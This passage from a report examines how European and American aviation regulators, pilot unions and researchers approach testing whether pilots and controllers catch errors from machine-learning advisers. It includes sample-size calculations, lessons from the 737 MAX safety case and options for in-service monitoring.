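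The proposal sorts systems by how much authority they have and then matches the required evidence to the safety risk. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that it would at first limit how critical a function AI may perform, and that it would stop safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers could still retrain a model, but only offline and through a documented change process. This would help supervisors a little, because a system's weak spots would not change while they were on duty, though they could still change with each update.

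None of this is binding yet. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to Ryan. A second proposal, originally planned for 2026, is supposed to connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations on aircrew, controller licensing and air traffic services among those affected, so the new rules could change what pilots and controllers have to learn as well as what manufacturers build.

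The proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper goes further than the NPA because it covers Level 3. EASA says the human user may be remote or absent in these operations. A test of supervision would then have to include the time it takes to reach that person and explain the problem. The paper remains guidance. European and American committees are also still writing a joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that its status in October was "draft", with publication planned for 31 December 2026.

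Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A European Parliament summary gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component under the EU's sectoral laws. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Its full title, quoted in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shows that it changes the aviation Basic Regulation too.

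When the detailed requirements will apply in cockpits and control rooms depends on when EASA and the Commission finish the aviation rules, so the 2028 date is a poor guide, even though it appears to be the relevant one. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or Level 3A system to win approval before 2035. If that forecast holds, the most urgent task for the next few years is to test how people handle advice from machine-learning systems.

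### Which objectives can be measured?

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets objectives for developers and describes them as a first usable set, not definitive guidance. Four of its subjects bear directly on supervision:

| Subject | What the developer should do | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of explanations | Decide when an explanation appears, given the urgency of the situation | How many people decide correctly in time, with and without the explanation |
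| Cross-checking | Enable the system to request validation of its decisions where procedures call for it | How often people consult independent data, and how many wrong decisions they approve |
| Shared situation awareness | Help the person and the system work from the same picture | Answers to questions during a pause in the simulation, compared with the simulator's record |
| Overreliance | Keep users from relying on the system more than they should | How much wrong output people accept, compared with the errors of people who have no system |

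A developer can easily show an inspector that an explanation appears within two seconds, or that the screen asks the pilot to confirm, but that doesn't show that the feature prevents errors. Skitka's students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, and it made no difference to how many wrong instructions they followed. The measurements in the last column take more work because they all require the system to be wrong at least some of the time.

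Shared situation awareness is the easiest of the four to measure badly. A researcher can pause the simulation, ask the controller which aircraft will come into conflict in the next five minutes, and score the answer by whether it matches the software's prediction. But the two may match because the controller has just read the prediction, which could be wrong. The researcher needs to compare the answer with what the aircraft do when the simulation resumes.

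In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from November 2025, Waller moves overreliance from EASA's ethics objectives to human factors. That seems right, since human factors specialists have methods for measuring it. The slides also list the risk of de-skilling, which is harder to test before approval because skills take months to fade. A manufacturer could test how users perform without the system when they start using it and again a year later, but the system would already be in service by the second test.

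EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk, but this approach depends on the human supervisor more than it may seem to. In its paper for the September conference of aviation authorities, EASA suggested that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A person who looks at the tool's answer first and then checks whether it seems reasonable is not very independent. A company that wants lighter treatment on these grounds should have to show how many of the tool's errors its checkers find. In the same paper, EASA suggests a good question for authorities to ask applicants: "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?"

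### The American approach

The FAA has published principles rather than detailed AI specifications. Its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from existing aviation rules and favours beginning with low-risk uses. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in operation, and calls for separate safety assurance methods for each. It treats problems between people and automation as ordinary human factors problems unless AI brings a risk that other automation does not.

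This has the advantage of keeping decades of research in use. The exception for new risks will have to be broad, though, because it covers both errors without a warning flag and weak spots that move after an update. The boundary is also less clear than it appears in the roadmap, which describes the risk models in ACAS X as products of machine learning, although a computer calculated that system's table from a model that engineers wrote.

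EASA writes about "human-AI teaming", but the FAA wants designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they may lead a pilot to expect human abilities and human kinds of mistakes. Under the FAA's roadmap, AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot", and the designer stays accountable for it. This concern seems reasonable, since a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may assume that it would mention a full airport. However, nobody seems to have tested whether a system's name affects how often people check it.

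FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) is more directly useful to someone designing a test. It classifies automation one task at a time, by whether the pilot has to monitor it and whether the pilot can do the task. Each category suggests a different test:

| FAA category | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? | What a test would need to show |
|---|---|---|---|
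| Assistive | Yes | Yes | The pilot notices wrong help |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | The pilot notices a failure and takes over in time |
| Alternative | No, while it is operating | Yes | The pilot can take up the task when conditions rule the automation out |
| Autonomous | No | No | The system is safe enough without the pilot |

The framework lists over-reliance and loss of practice among the challenges, and states that traditional methods for assessing failures "do not consider the range of pilot behavior and performance". It calls for criteria to judge whether pilots can monitor and intervene, but does not supply those criteria.

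The FAA's *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) covers air traffic control tools that issue alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans. It is for developers and for the managers who buy such systems. Its guidance for buyers matters because the FAA runs American air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, so it assesses the tools it buys, such as SMART. House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA assessed SMART's risks, according to Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*.

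### How much authority should the pilot keep?

Pilot unions want tighter limits than either regulator has proposed. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation IFALPA set out their joint position in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* in December 2025. The paper says that AI should give a pilot options, "never a fixed outcome", along with how it selected them and how confident it is in each. The pilot should choose, start any action and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. The paper also calls systems whose reasoning nobody can trace unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control. ECA told Halldale that it would also caution against rules that could seem to give AI even limited operational authority, a position that is hard to reconcile with Level 2B.

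The unions' best argument is that as long as the law holds the pilot accountable for the result, the pilot needs enough control and understanding to answer for it. The unions also want trust in AI to follow from certification, training and knowledge of the system's limits, which is close to what researchers mean by calibrated trust. They reject efforts to promote trust for its own sake.

Offering options protects less reliably than the position paper implies. The diversion software left the choice to the pilot, and nine of 16 pilots still went to Hanover. For some tasks, such as the one TCAS performs, a fixed outcome is safer. The unions' rule would bar a learned system from that job even if it performed better.

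The demand for traceable reasoning would also exclude most neural networks if authorities took it literally. Katz and colleagues proved some safety properties of a collision-avoidance network but could not explain why its parameters had their particular values. A regulator could reasonably accept such a proof for a narrow function and still refuse a system that recommends airports, because nobody can list everything the recommendation should take into account.

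There is a good case for more automation. In its framework, the FAA credits automation with reducing mid-air collisions, loss of control and crashes into terrain. Manufacturers keep finding new tasks to automate. Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* that in October 2026 the FAA proposed conditions for an automated take-off system on Embraer's E195-E2, billed as the first for commercial passenger jets. EASA says some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. Requiring the same evidence for a tool that suggests a radio frequency as for one that turns aircraft would delay useful tools without making anyone much safer.

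Human authority can also make results worse. Let a share *e* of a system's outputs be wrong, let the supervisor correct a share *d* of those, and let the supervisor spoil a share *s* of the right ones by rejecting them for something worse. The supervisor reduces the number of errors only if

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*s*.

If one output in 100 is wrong and the supervisor corrects 70% of the errors, supervision reduces the total number of errors only if the supervisor spoils fewer than about 0.7% of the good outputs. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the limit falls to about 0.07%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a supervisor who causes ten short delays and prevents one collision is well worth having. Still, a right to override can't be considered a safety benefit until someone has counted how often people use it to correct errors and how often they introduce new ones.

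### What the 737 MAX safety case assumed

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, a function that moved the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing's angle to the air was too steep. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS used rules written by engineers, not machine learning.

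Regulators let manufacturers count on pilots to deal with failures. According to EASA, quoted by FlightGlobal, a safety assessment may rate the consequences of a failure as less severe because the crew is expected to respond, and whether the crew does so "directly affects the classification". The classification determines how reliable the equipment must be. Under the usual guidance, a "major" failure should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one less than about once in a billion flight hours and never from a single fault.

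Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major hazard. It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser movement and counter it with the controls or an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In September 2019, the NTSB reported that the accident crews had not responded as Boeing assumed. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser movement in a simulator, but it had not simulated the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots therefore dealt only with the stabiliser movement. In the accidents, the same false signal that triggered MCAS also activated the stick shaker and caused conflicting instrument readings.

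The assumption about pilots had been tested to some extent, but in conditions that made it easy to confirm. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure would produce and that the FAA develop better methods of validating assumptions about pilots. MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its absence from the pilots' manuals were also serious faults, which better testing of pilots would not have fixed.

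An error in the assumed pilot response directly affects the estimated accident rate. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 hours. If pilots handle 99.9% of cases, it leads to one accident in 100 million hours. If they handle 90%, the rate is 100 times higher, at one accident in a million hours. A safety case for a learned adviser has the same structure whenever it depends on the controller catching the adviser's errors.

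### Defining and hiding the failures

To test how en-route controllers supervise a machine-learning system that proposes headings, for example, researchers would need a list of failures before recruiting participants, with the correct action and a deadline for each. The list might include a heading that sends one of two conflicting aircraft toward a third, a conflict for which the system gives no advice, and high-confidence advice in traffic outside the system's operational design domain. The best source is errors the system made during development. Errors invented for the test may be more obvious than those a trained model makes, which would make participants look more vigilant than they are.

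The 737 MAX shows why tests must reproduce each failure together with everything that would accompany it. If a faulty radar feed causes the wrong heading, the aircraft labels that depend on the same feed should be wrong too. If the failure is likely to happen during the busiest part of a storm, the test should use that level of traffic.

A test should record both whether the controller detects a failure and whether they do so in time to act. For example, two airliners that are 35 nautical miles apart and closing head-on at 15 miles a minute will be five miles apart in two minutes. If it takes 45 seconds for the controller to speak, the pilot to reply and the aircraft to turn far enough, the controller has 75 seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do. A controller who notices it after 90 seconds has detected the failure but missed the deadline.

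The failure then has to be hidden among correct advice. Each controller could work six one-hour sessions over several days, with about 30 pieces of advice an hour, and encounter one failure at a random point in the last two sessions. One error in 180 pieces of advice is still frequent for a good system, but the controller has no earlier error to learn from. A few controllers should encounter no failure, so that participants can't count on one. Everyone should get the briefing that ordinary users will get, including any warning that the system can be wrong. They should also have their normal workload, since people catch failures very well when they have only one display to watch.

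Test failures will be hard to keep secret because controllers on the same watch talk about their tools. If an aircraft turns the wrong way in one controller's test, the whole room may know by the third day. Researchers could test everyone on a watch within a short period, or give them different failures.

If 20 controllers correct the error after an average of 25 seconds and nine never do, the average describes only the 20 who succeeded. A better measure is the share of all 29 who had corrected the error by 15, 30, 60 and 75 seconds.

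### How many people does the test need?

The first-failure effect makes such a test expensive, because each participant can give only one yes or no. If the true share of people who catch the failure is *p*, the chance that all *n* participants catch it is *pⁿ*. To claim with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above 90%, the researchers need a result that would be unlikely if it were 90% or lower:

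0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4.

That means 29 participants, all of whom must succeed. For a catch rate above 99%, the same calculation gives 299.

MAHALO had 32 controllers. If the study had given each of them one hidden wrong heading and all of them had caught it, the result could have supported a claim of a 90% catch rate. A 99% claim would take more than nine times as many controllers, which may be more than a small country's air traffic service employs.

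A single miss sinks the claim, and this is hard on good systems. Even if 99% of controllers would catch the failure, the chance that all 29 do is only about 75%. Researchers can allow for a miss or two if they decide on it beforehand and recruit more people:

| Misses allowed | Participants for a claim above 90% | Participants for a claim above 99% | Chance of passing the 90% test if the true rate is 99% |
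|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 98% |

Testers must not start with 29 people and add 17 more after seeing one miss, because this gives the system a second chance to pass and lowers the true confidence below 95%.

These numbers apply to one kind of failure. If 29 controllers all reject a dangerous heading, that doesn't show whether they would notice a conflict the system failed to flag, and Skitka's training results suggest that performance on the two can differ considerably. Testing five kinds of failure, with 29 people for each, would take 145 people. The formula also assumes that participants resemble the people who will use the system. Testing volunteers who like new technology, or instructors whose job is to look for mistakes, could produce misleading results at any sample size.

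Giving 29 people ten failures each would save money, but the 290 observations wouldn't be independent, because a careful controller tends to be careful every time. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of failures per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's responses are. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.3, the 290 observations are equivalent to about 78 independent ones. Nine out of ten observations would also come from people who already knew that the system could fail. Later failures are still useful for comparing displays or types of error, as long as the report separates them from the first failures.

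What catch rate to ask for depends on how often the system is wrong and how many uncaught errors are tolerable. For an adviser that is wrong once in 10,000 times:

| Tolerable uncaught errors | Catch rate needed | Participants, if none may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 pieces of advice | 90% | 29 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 2,995 |

A developer who needs the 99.9% catch rate in the last row cannot demonstrate it with professional controllers, and nothing in the research on automation makes such a rate plausible. The developer can instead make the learned function err less often, put a conventional check between it and the controller, or use it for a less critical task.

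### Comparing the person, the machine and both

The rate at which controllers catch the system's errors doesn't show on its own whether the human and the system work well together. If 70% of controllers catch a wrong heading, the other 30% may have relied too much on the adviser, or the conflict may be one that 30% would have missed without it. The test therefore needs a comparison group that works the same traffic by hand. It also needs a run of the system with nobody intervening, which takes only computer time.

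If controllers with the adviser miss more conflicts than those without it in the cases where it fails, the adviser has weakened their own search. It may still be worth having if controllers do much better with it in all other cases. If the system does better overall alone than with a controller, the controller's interventions do more harm than good, and the designers should find out which good advice controllers reject and why. Project Bluebird's examination covers only the machine by itself.

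Comparing two groups takes more people than testing one group against a pass mark. Researchers need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% without the adviser to 70% with it, at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 95% to 90%, they need about 435 in each. Trials with eight or nine people per group, which are common in this field, can detect only very large effects.

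A regulator could therefore ask for a pass mark on first failures, limited to the few that would be most dangerous, and a comparison across the whole workload that is large enough to reveal serious harm. A test that large is expensive for one air traffic service, but several services buying the same system could share the cost. They would need to use the same procedures and training, because Procter and Rouncefield found that even watches within one country use a tool differently.

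### What monitoring in service can add

Simulator tests are small, and participants know that someone is watching. Once a system is in service, its use provides thousands of hours of ordinary work. EASA's proposal would require organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. In its September paper, EASA tells authorities to ask how an applicant will detect misuse, unexpected behaviour and declining performance.

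Evidence accumulates fairly quickly if somebody can identify the errors. An adviser that gives 1,000 headings a day and is wrong once in 10,000 times makes about 36 errors a year. Separate software could replay the recorded traffic, calculate where each proposed heading would have led, and pick out the dangerous ones. Analysts could then see how many of these the controllers had caught. Without the replay, analysts could not tell an accepted error that caused no incident from good advice.

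Model updates limit how many errors can be counted for each version. If the developer replaces the model every three months, there are only about nine errors per version, and catching all nine supports claiming a catch rate of no more than about 70%. Results from the old version are still relevant, but they become less relevant the more the new version's errors differ.

Monitoring can pick up a change in behaviour before it leads to a missed error. If controllers who used to take eight seconds to accept a heading now take two, they may have got better at judging the advice or stopped judging it. Recordings of where they looked would help show which. The unions accept biometric monitoring, such as eye tracking, only for support and safety, and only if participation is voluntary and nobody is punished. They also want collective consent before anyone uses pilots' operational data to develop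 AI. If a service ignored these conditions, people might game the indicators, which would make the data useless for safety.

Airport security tests screeners more directly, using X-ray machines that add images of fake weapons to pictures of real bags and record whether the screener reacts. An air traffic service can't do the same with live advice, because a controller who accepted an error would misdirect a real aircraft. It could instead hide errors in the simulator sessions that controllers already attend for refresher training. Repeating this every year would show whether vigilance falls as controllers get used to the system, although they would soon expect the errors.

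Reports of failures caught in time matter as much as reports of accidents. EASA's *Analysis of occurrence reports and determination of possible unsafe conditions* (2023) proposes ways for manufacturers to search their incident reports for unsafe conditions caused by human performance. On the evening before the Indonesian 737 MAX crash, a different crew had the same MCAS failure in the same aircraft, stopped the stabiliser and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's defect report left out the stick shaker activation and the procedure they had used to regain control. The crew that took off the next morning did not know about either.
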